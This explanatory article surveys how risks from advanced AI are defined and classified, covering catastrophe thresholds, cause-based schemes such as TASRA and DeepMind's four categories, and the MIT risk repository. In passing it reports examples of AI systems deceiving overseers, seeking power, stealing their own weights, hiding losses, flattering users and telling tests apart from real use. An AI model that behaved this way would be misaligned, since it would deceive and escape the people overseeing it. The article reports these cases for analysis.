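# The main risks from advanced AI: how they are classified, how each arises and which to prevent first

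## What is meant by a risk from advanced AI

Risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways the most capable AI systems could cause large-scale harm. People may use the systems to hurt others, the systems may behave in ways their developers did not intend, or harm may build up as firms and governments everywhere come to depend on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official account of these risks. It is a review by more than 100 experts that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England.

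### The systems in question

That review covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which does only one. The most familiar examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers feed a network of simple connected units an enormous amount of text, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the output. The model learns skills such as translating a letter or repairing software through this process, not from rules its developers wrote, and even they find it hard to predict which skills a new model will have.

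An AI agent is a system of this kind that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. It may browse the web, create files or hand parts of the job to other agents. This matters for risk because an agent's bad action may take effect before anyone has looked at it, whereas a person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it has any effect.

In late 2026 these systems are very good at work whose result a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes half the time. Since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment,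 Shetty and colleagues (2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The fast gains continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. METR (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models, was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

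The size of the gap between AI performance on tests and at work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI. The extrapolation implied that the best models could complete tasks that take humans 26.7 hours with 80% success. OpenAI's own estimate from real work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, so the comparison may miss the strongest systems. If the general pattern holds, dangers that arise from work with checkable results, such as finding flaws in software, should arrive sooner than dangers that require months of good judgment in messy surroundings.

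### From hazard to harm

Risk analysts split the path to harm into steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the terms for these steps from international standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is what the event leads to. Likelihood is the chance that the whole sequence will occur within a stated period, and severity is how bad the consequence would be. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity.

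In one of Chin's examples, the hazard is an AI model that knows a great deal about dangerous pathogens. The event is someone releasing a biological weapon that the model helped to make, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The likelihood depends on how many people would try, how much the model helps them, and how much they still need laboratories, materials and practical experience. The severity depends on the pathogen and on how quickly health services respond.

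The hazard here is not yet a harm, since the same knowledge is also used in medical research. Chin concedes that choosing which step to call the hazard is partly subjective. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any event or activity that could cause harm, which combines two of the steps. The stricter usage is worth keeping because different people can intervene at different steps. A developer can restrict what the model will explain, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers, and a health ministry can monitor wastewater for early signs of an outbreak.

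Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI the chance of such an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and that it would kill a million people. The expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If a new model raises the chance to 3 in 1,000, the expected harm rises to 3,000 deaths a year, of which the model adds 2,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates baseline harm from AI-enabled harm in this way and argues that safety limits should rest on expected harm. The method makes unlike risks comparable, but it doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. An expected 2,000 deaths a year could be a steady toll that a society notices and works to reduce, or a disaster that comes after centuries without any deaths. Most of the large AI risks also have no track record from which to estimate their likelihood.

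### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Societal harm is the broadest term for the scale of a harm. It covers damage to many people or to the institutions they share, such as widespread fraud, discrimination or a loss of trust in news, and it can be serious without being a catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm far beyond ordinary accidents and crimes. Chin defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Existential risks are a subset of catastrophic risks. Extinction is the obvious case, though a permanent worldwide tyranny might also qualify. A war that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe under almost any definition, but it would not be existential if humanity recovered.

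The word "catastrophic" is the hardest to define, because authors set its threshold to suit their purpose. Chin wants a term for world-scale disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, needed a top level for a five-point scale on which 272 experts could rate very different harms. Legislators need a threshold that triggers duties for companies, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the one that California and New York have adopted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets a similar threshold, in line with the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan. Companies often write "severe harm" instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's definition, but some companies don't define the term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability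 Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who had to consult a British government scale and construct their own definition of "severe harm" before they could check Google DeepMind's argument.

| Where the threshold appears | Term | Deaths or injuries | Other harm that also qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe | 800 million deaths | – |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths | Severe disruption of the global social and political order |
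| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| Company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Severe harm | Thousands dead or injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| British scale cited in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | Severe harm | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
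| California and New York laws, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | AI catastrophe | Dozens of casualties | Billions of dollars |

The figures of 800 million deaths and 50 deaths or injuries differ by a factor of 16 million. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under Californian law but as "substantial", two levels below the top, on the scale of Saeri and colleagues.

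The money column is as questionable as the deaths column. Saeri and colleagues put $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while the Californian figures imply $20 million per death. An expert who gives some risk a 10% chance of catastrophe on the survey's scale may therefore have had in mind a very expensive financial crash that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different ways of reaching the threshold, and that an entrenched authoritarian order, which their scale also places at the top, might belong with 100 million deaths. A probability of "catastrophe" therefore means very little unless the threshold is given with it.

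### The usual short list

Introductions to the subject tend to name the same six risks. All of them appear in the overview of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit:

- Manipulation is the use of AI to change what people believe or do without their full awareness, for instance with propaganda that adapts to each reader.
- Surveillance means that governments or companies use AI to watch people on a scale no human staff could manage.
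- Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a human decision to strike.
- Job loss follows if employers replace human labour with AI faster than new work appears.
- Concentration of power means that the few who control the strongest systems gain a lasting hold over everyone else.
- Loss of human control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

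This list works as a set of topics, but its entries are hard to count or rank as risks because they are different sorts of thing. Weapons are tools, and surveillance and manipulation are activities. Job loss, concentration of power and loss of control are outcomes, which the tools and activities can help to bring about. For example, a government might track its opponents with AI, flood them with tailored propaganda and send armed drones against those who still protest. That single chain of events falls under four of the six entries, so anyone who estimated the four separately and added the results would count the same victims several times. The Center for AI Safety itself warns that surveillance and autonomous weapons may make oppressive concentrations of power possible.

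People can also easily mistake two risks for one when they share a name. "Loss of control" can mean that a single system evades its operators or that a society gradually hands over decisions until people can no longer take them back. These have the same outcome but little else in common, so a measure that prevents one may do nothing about the other.

The list also leaves out some risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the experts in the 2026 survey placed among the most severe. Longer lists can still have overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues used 24 categories, including "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Researchers have responded with classification schemes, some of which group risks by cause and others by kind of harm. The choice of scheme affects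 which risks look large and who seems responsible for them.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Once a risk is defined, governments still have to decide when to act on it. They face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to the risk.

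Some of the delay is ordinary, since it takes years to learn how a technology affects wages or elections. Other causes are more particular to AI. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know, test results are a poor guide to real-world danger, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take humans about 24 hours. The leading model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached around 12. By early March, Cotra (2026) was calling the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The successor's measurement was very uncertain, with a 95%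 confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so legislators who wanted a firm number before acting would not have had one.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in software, but for risks that depend on future abilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. If regulators wait a year to act on AI-assisted scams, more people are defrauded in the meantime, but the data improve. Waiting improves the data on an existential risk much less, because there can be no record of past cases. This is a reason to act early on the gravest risks. However, thin evidence is also what one would expect if a feared pathway did not exist, and precautions against it would still cost money and prevent some useful applications.

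If-then commitments partly address this problem. A company or regulator decides in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of capability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically take this form. The approach needs a clear trigger that specifies a likelihood as well as a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's definition of "severe harm" and scores that company 0% for fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the company named a size of harm but attached no probability to any specific risk.

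## Grouping the risks by cause

Many schemes for classifying AI risks group harms by cause, because knowing how a harm arises gives some idea of where to interrupt it. In the late 2010s, most analysts worked with two causes, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, such as a voice-cloning scam. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

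### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out harms that involve neither a bad actor nor a broken system. Analysts who look for misuse or accidents stop at the last step of the causal chain, which is the person who did the harm or the system that failed. The chain is often much longer, and an earlier step may be a better place to intervene.

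Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is more an illustration than a proof.

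The AI counterpart concerns nuclear deterrence, which works only while each side believes that enough of its missiles would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI analysis of surveillance data let a rival find a country's hidden submarines and missiles, that country would be less sure it could retaliate. Even if its aims were purely defensive, its government might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI system.

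"Structure" here means the incentives and circumstances under which people act. A cause is structural if the risk would have been about the same even if one person or company had behaved better, because others faced the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

Structure also affects how people build and run AI. Investigators of a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018 found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision software,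 but better software alone would not have removed the pressure on the engineers.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats the crash as both an accident and a structural harm. On this reading, structure is a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, rather than a third category alongside the other two. Asking what share of AI risk is structural then makes no sense, but one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

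Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticized the original pair of categories ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger argued that "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which people call accidents and still blame on Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounds as if no one did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will simply ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less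 careful.

Some of this disagreement is about a word, but the pair also has no obvious place for a danger that somebody knew about and chose to accept. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers the finer scale that lawyers use. It runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident (which nobody could have expected). The Uber engineers seem to belong somewhere around recklessness or negligence.

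### Four sources of catastrophe

In 2023 the two-way split gave way to longer lists. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave competition a category of its own and separated the failings of organisations from those of AI systems:

- Malicious use covers people who deliberately cause harm, for example through bioterrorism, propaganda or mass surveillance. The proposed remedies include restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers.
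- An AI race is competition that pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Safety regulation and international coordination are meant to relieve the pressure.
- Organisational risks are accidents that grow out of complex technology and the institutions that run it, as at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The remedies are audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
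- Rogue AIs are systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive the people in charge of them. Here the authors mostly propose technical research.

Separating organisational risks from rogue AIs is useful because a laboratory that carelessly leaks a model has a different problem from one whose model is deceiving it. The list also splits some familiar topics across categories. Gradual loss of control comes under the AI race, loss of control to a single system under rogue AIs, and the deliberate release of an uncontrollable agent under malicious use. Someone who wants to prevent loss of control has to deal with all three.

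### Accountability as a decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a scheme that no harm could escape. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who start with the outcome they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with questions until every case has a place. Their starting point is that AI technology has brought about harm on the scale of a society. The questions concern the people who created it:

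1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. If there is such a group, did it expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. If it expected a major impact, did it also expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected".
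4. If it foresaw the risk, did it intend to harm anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. If it intended harm, was it acting for a state? If not, the harm is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If it was, the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Type 1 has a precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

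Critch and Russell illustrate Types 2 to 4 with invented stories. In a Type 2 story, a free advice chatbot spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it. It gives whole groups of friends the same advice to get away from their stress, and they leave their jobs and colleges together. In a Type 3 story, an email assistant learns from the drafts that users choose to send. Users approve more drafts that include a worrying explanation, so the assistant produces more of them, and over the years many people come to distrust one another. In the Type 4 story, a company has a similarly harmful product. Its employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy.

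The harm can look much the same in all of these stories, but the remedy depends on how much the creators knew. For Type 2, Critch and Russell suggest systems that predict and limit their own impact and act more cautiously as the number of copies grows. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch helps that person, but a million copies doing the same ruin the park for everyone. The email company should have measured how its product affected users as well as how much they used it. For Type 4, they want outside auditors and systems that auditors can understand, because the owners have little wish to look closely. Type 1 needs a regulator that can see many firms' algorithms at once, since no single firm can see how they all interact.

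### Sorting by who the adversary is

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), groups together risks that similar measures would reduce. It plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at least equals the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The grouping depends mostly on who, if anyone, is the adversary.

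In misuse, the adversary is the user, who has the system do harm that its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes such harm itself. A mistake has no adversary, because the system does not know that its output will do damage. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm. The 2019 paper used the same test, and Dafoe is an author of both papers.

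Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They count a system as knowing the reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A chatbot that flatters users because human raters rewarded flattery is therefore misaligned, while one that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has made a mistake. The distinction is useful because engineers can look for misalignment by examining the model, but for the other three categories they also have to study where and how people use it.

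Shah and colleagues set aside two of their four categories, mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. Developers can test a system, release it in stages and add a "shield", a program that checks each action before the system carries it out. The exceptions that worry them are military uses and research in which an AI system accidentally invents something dangerous. They exclude structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. That is reasonable in an engineering plan, but it leaves any risk a company labels structural mainly for others to address.

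Bengio and colleagues use three categories in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*:

- Malicious use includes criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so mistakes and misalignment share a category.
- Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The examples are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

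The *International AI Safety Report* has no risk section devoted to surveillance, autonomous weapons or concentration of power. It also uses "systemic" differently from the EU. In the EU's AI Act, the word refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Chin notes that the EU's code of practice for such models lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies both as malicious use.

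*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also has three categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Accidents, which were half of the original scheme, are no longer a category. The paper treats them, along with races between developers and corporate indifference, as "amplifiers" that make every risk more likely and more severe.

### One failure in every scheme

An invented case illustrates the differences. A brokerage builds an AI system to trade government bonds. Its rivals bring out faster systems, so its managers cut the testing period from six months to three weeks. Soon afterwards, prices fall in a pattern that did not occur in testing. The system sells heavily, other firms' systems sell in response, and the market stops functioning for long enough to ruin several pension funds.

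| Scheme | Where the case belongs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, with a structural cause | More robust software; a testing rule that binds every firm |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race and organisational risks | Safety regulation; audits and a better safety culture inside the firm |
| Critch and Russell | Type 3 if the managers foresaw no serious risk, Type 4 if they did, Type 1 if no single group was accountable | Measuring effects on outsiders; outside audits; oversight of the whole market |
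| Shah and colleagues | Mistake, or structural risk if fixing one firm would not have helped | Testing, shields and staged release; new norms or institutions |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, or systemic risk if widespread use of such systems caused the collapse | Technical safeguards; a financial system that can absorb the shock |

Who has to act depends on what caused the crash. If it was a mistake, the remedy falls to the engineers, and if it was an organisational failure, to the board. If the cause was a race between firms, neither can do enough alone. A firm that went back to six months of testing would lose business to its rivals, and one of their hastily tested systems could cause the next crash, so the testing rule has to bind every firm. But that rule might achieve little if the selling came from an interaction between systems that each worked properly on their own. The market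 would then need a supervisor who can watch all the systems together.

So the choice of remedy depends less on the label than on whether the market would have collapsed if this one firm had tested its system properly. The schemes are useful here because they prompt people to ask that question, which investigators could try to answer by simulating the day without the firm's trades.

Small changes in the facts would also change how the case is classified. If a memo showed that the firm's risk officer had warned of a crash, the case would be Type 4 instead of Type 3. If the system had learned to hide its losses, the failure would be misalignment, and the remedy would be closer oversight of the system's behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe how something similar could happen. If a trading system is rewarded for making money and penalised only when someone catches it insider trading, its training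 rewards undetected fraud.

### Overlap, gaps and remedies

Shah and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, and Grey and Segerie all concede that their categories overlap. This is hard to avoid, because the categories describe different aspects of an event. Misuse is about what somebody wanted, malfunction is about what broke, and structure is about why people were under pressure to take the risk. A single event can involve all three. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the trained parameters that someone would need to run a copy.

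Critch and Russell's types do exclude one another in principle, because each case leaves the tree at a single point. But sorting a case requires knowing what the creators expected. This may be impossible to establish before a disaster, and afterwards the creators have a strong incentive to misreport it. The tree is also hard to apply to users who are not creators. Suppose a terrorist fits explosives to a commercial delivery drone. The drone's makers meant no harm, so a strict reading of the questions leads to one of the first four types, yet Critch and Russell discuss the repurposing of delivery drones under criminal weaponisation. The case belongs there only if whoever modifies a technology counts as one of its creators.

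The tree's strength is that it covers every harm, though Critch and Russell acknowledge that complete coverage is easy to achieve. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all, but it would be useless. Gaps in a classification can still matter, however. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company used the company's own model to seize power, that would be neither misuse nor misalignment, and it would hardly be a mistake. It would not be structural either, if that person could have prevented it by changing their mind. Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, but this omission is awkward because a company has little incentive to look for that risk in itself.

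No scheme has become standard. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists TASRA among many frameworks. Chin calls the categorisation in such overviews "fairly subjective" and prefers to describe each risk by several properties.

The best defence of overlapping categories is that they are meant to help find remedies. Critch and Russell judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions, and by that standard a case can appear twice without harm. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues advise starting with the measures for each category involved. One reader of Krueger's post made a similar argument using guns as the example. Better safety protocols can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better international relations can help prevent wars. The defence works well in the bond-market case because testing,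 audits, a common rule and market-wide supervision are compatible, and a regulator who went through every scheme would find all four.

Overlap does still lead to double counting, as with the usual short list, if someone adds up estimates for separate categories.

The remedies can also conflict, although the defence assumes they are compatible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI, which means making it pursue the goals people give it, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to kill people. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the danger from aligned systems, they recommend more robust models, controls on what AI systems can do and, above all, good governance. A developer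 who simply combines the remedies for each category could therefore reduce one risk while increasing another.

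## Grouping the risks by harm and by their properties

Classifying risks by cause puts a faked video of a politician and a home-made nerve agent under the same heading, malicious use. That helps people who work to stop malicious users, but a health ministry preparing for casualties needs a list sorted by type of harm. Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and nine colleagues compiled the largest such list, a public database called the AI Risk Repository.

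### The MIT repository

*The AI risk repository* collects risks that other people had already described. A search in 2024 found 17,288 papers and reports. Two researchers screened them with software that learned from their decisions and moved likely candidates to the front, and they stopped once relevant papers no longer appeared. They kept 43 documents, and experts' recommendations had added another 31 by December 2025. The repository has 1,725 entries from these 74 documents, but the number of separate risks must be smaller. If ten documents mention privacy, it appears at least ten times, and the repository counts both a document's broad categories and their subcategories.

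The researchers could not fit the entries into one classification because the documents described risks at two levels. Some, like Critch and Russell's decision tree, explain how harm comes about, while others list particular hazards and harms without explaining their causes. For example, "diffusion of responsibility" is a category in the first kind of document and "noisy training data" is one in the second, and neither can be restated in terms of the other. They therefore sorted the entries twice, once by cause and once by domain.

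To build each classification, the team took a published scheme, tried it on a sample of entries, changed it where entries didn't fit, and repeated the process. The domains began as a 2022 list of risks from language models. That list had no categories for failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on them or races between developers.

The classification by cause has three parts. "Entity" is whether a human or an AI system made the decision that led to the harm. "Intent" is whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal. "Timing" is whether the harm arose before or after the system was deployed to users. Each part also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

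AI systems are the listed cause in 42% of entries and humans in 38%, while intentional and unintentional harms account for 35% each. Far more entries concern harm after deployment (62%) than before it (13%). In an earlier version of *The AI risk repository*, with 1,612 entries, the most common combination was a human deliberately causing harm after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment (15%). These two combinations roughly match the "misuse" and "accidents" of the old two-way split, and together they make up only a third of the entries.

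All these percentages measure what people have written about, so a danger that appears in fifty documents may be no more likely than one that appears in two.

The second classification has 7 domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 attacks on AI systems |
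| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 centralised power and unfairly shared benefits; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devaluation of human effort; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm |
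| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

The numbers follow the published paper. The database's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps 4.2 and 4.3, so anyone combining data from the two should match names, not numbers.

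Some of the subdomains are things that can lead to harm rather than harms themselves. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are conditions that make harm more likely, and a dangerous capability is strictly a hazard. The list is still useful for checking what other lists leave out. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, which is a worrying gap now that companies run agents in large teams.

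The sorting is less reliable than the size of the database suggests. A single reviewer coded each entry and took some of them to the team for discussion. Nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

### Where the six familiar risks fall

The repository does not use the usual short list of six risks, but the descriptions of its subdomains show roughly where each one belongs.

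| Risk | Subdomains | What else those subdomains contain |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 4.1 and 4.3, with parts of 3.2 and 5.1 | Surveillance, ordinary fraud, plagiarism |
| Surveillance | 4.1, with part of 2.1 | Disinformation, accidental data leaks |
| Autonomous weapons | 4.2, or 7.3 if the weapon malfunctions | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Job loss | 6.2, with part of 6.3 | Poor working conditions, imitation of artists' work |
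| Concentration of power | 6.1 | Unequal access to AI |
| Loss of control | 5.2, 7.1 and 7.2 | Personal dependence on AI, capabilities useful to criminals |

None of the six has a subdomain to itself, so it is hard to tell from the database whether writers pay more attention to surveillance or to loss of control. In the earlier version, subdomain 4.1 holds 6% of the entries, but it combines surveillance with disinformation, so surveillance could account for most of that or very little. Loss of control is spread over subdomains 5.2, 7.1 and 7.2, which hold 3%, 7% and 4%. The total of 14% is too high, because 5.2 includes people who let an AI choose their meals and 7.2 includes models that could help a human build a weapon. Counting only 7.1 gives 7% but leaves out the gradual handover of decisions in 5.2. Adding the shares of documents instead would count a document three times if it covers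 all three subdomains.

The same problem affects other data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also sorts real incidents and AI laws by these domains, and the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues used the 24 subdomains as its categories. A high rating for 4.1 in such a survey could reflect worry about propaganda or about surveillance, so data collected by subdomain can't rank the six risks directly. With some work, a researcher could re-sort the database entries, since each comes with a quotation and a page number. Fixing the survey would require asking the experts new questions.

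### Systemic risks and their sources

Risto Uuk, one of Slattery's co-authors, also led *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review limited to risks that could affect a whole society or economy. It uses "systemic" in the EU's sense. Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, and the final review included 86 documents.

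From these they drew 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Harm to animals has a category here, but toxic content and fraud do not, although both have their own subdomains in the MIT repository.

The more useful feature is a separate list of 50 things that contribute to a harm, called sources. The usual short list of AI risks mixes these sources with the risks themselves. Concentration of power and loss of control are among the 13 risks, while surveillance, persuasion, weaponisation and the ability to automate jobs are among the 50 sources. The labour market disruption that results from automation counts as an economic risk.

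Risks and sources are not always easy to tell apart, though. For example, the taxonomy lists "governance", defined as AI being inherently hard to govern, as a risk, but "rapid development outpacing regulation" as a source. Uuk and colleagues present the taxonomy as a first version based on a quick reading of the 86 documents. They take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible.

"Irreversible change" differs from the other 12 harms because it describes how long a harm lasts. Almost any of the others could be irreversible, so it might work better as a property that an analyst can attach to any risk.

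### Chin's seven properties

Chin takes this approach and describes each risk by seven properties:

- Intent is whether the harm is deliberate.
- Competency is whether a model succeeds at something people don't want, such as designing a toxin, or fails at something they do want, such as braking in time.
- Entity is whether the harm comes from humans, an AI system or a combination.
- Polarity is whether one agent causes the harm or it arises from several agents interacting.
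- Linearity is whether each step leads simply to the next, or feedback loops and cascades can turn a minor fault into a disaster.
- Reach is whether the harm stays with those directly involved in an activity ("internalized") or spills over to third parties ("externalized").
- Order is whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of such an effect. If automation causes mass unemployment, that is first-order. Political breakdown in response to the unemployment is second-order.

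Grouping risks by their properties helps people choose measures against them. For instance, identity checks on customers suit intentional risks, and maps of how AI agents interact suit risks that involve many agents. Someone facing an unfamiliar risk can work out its properties and use measures that suit other risks with the same properties.

Chin rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, and wrote "variable" where a property was not central. The table below applies the same definitions to the usual six risks, with loss of control split in two. Its ratings are new, except that the last two rows repeat Chin's ratings in every column but reach.

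| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Variable | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Variable | Variable | First |
| Surveillance | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Autonomous weapons | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Externalized | First |
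| Job loss | Unintentional | Competent | Humans | Multi-agent | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Concentration of power | Variable | Competent | Humans | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Variable |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent or variable | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Externalized | First or variable |

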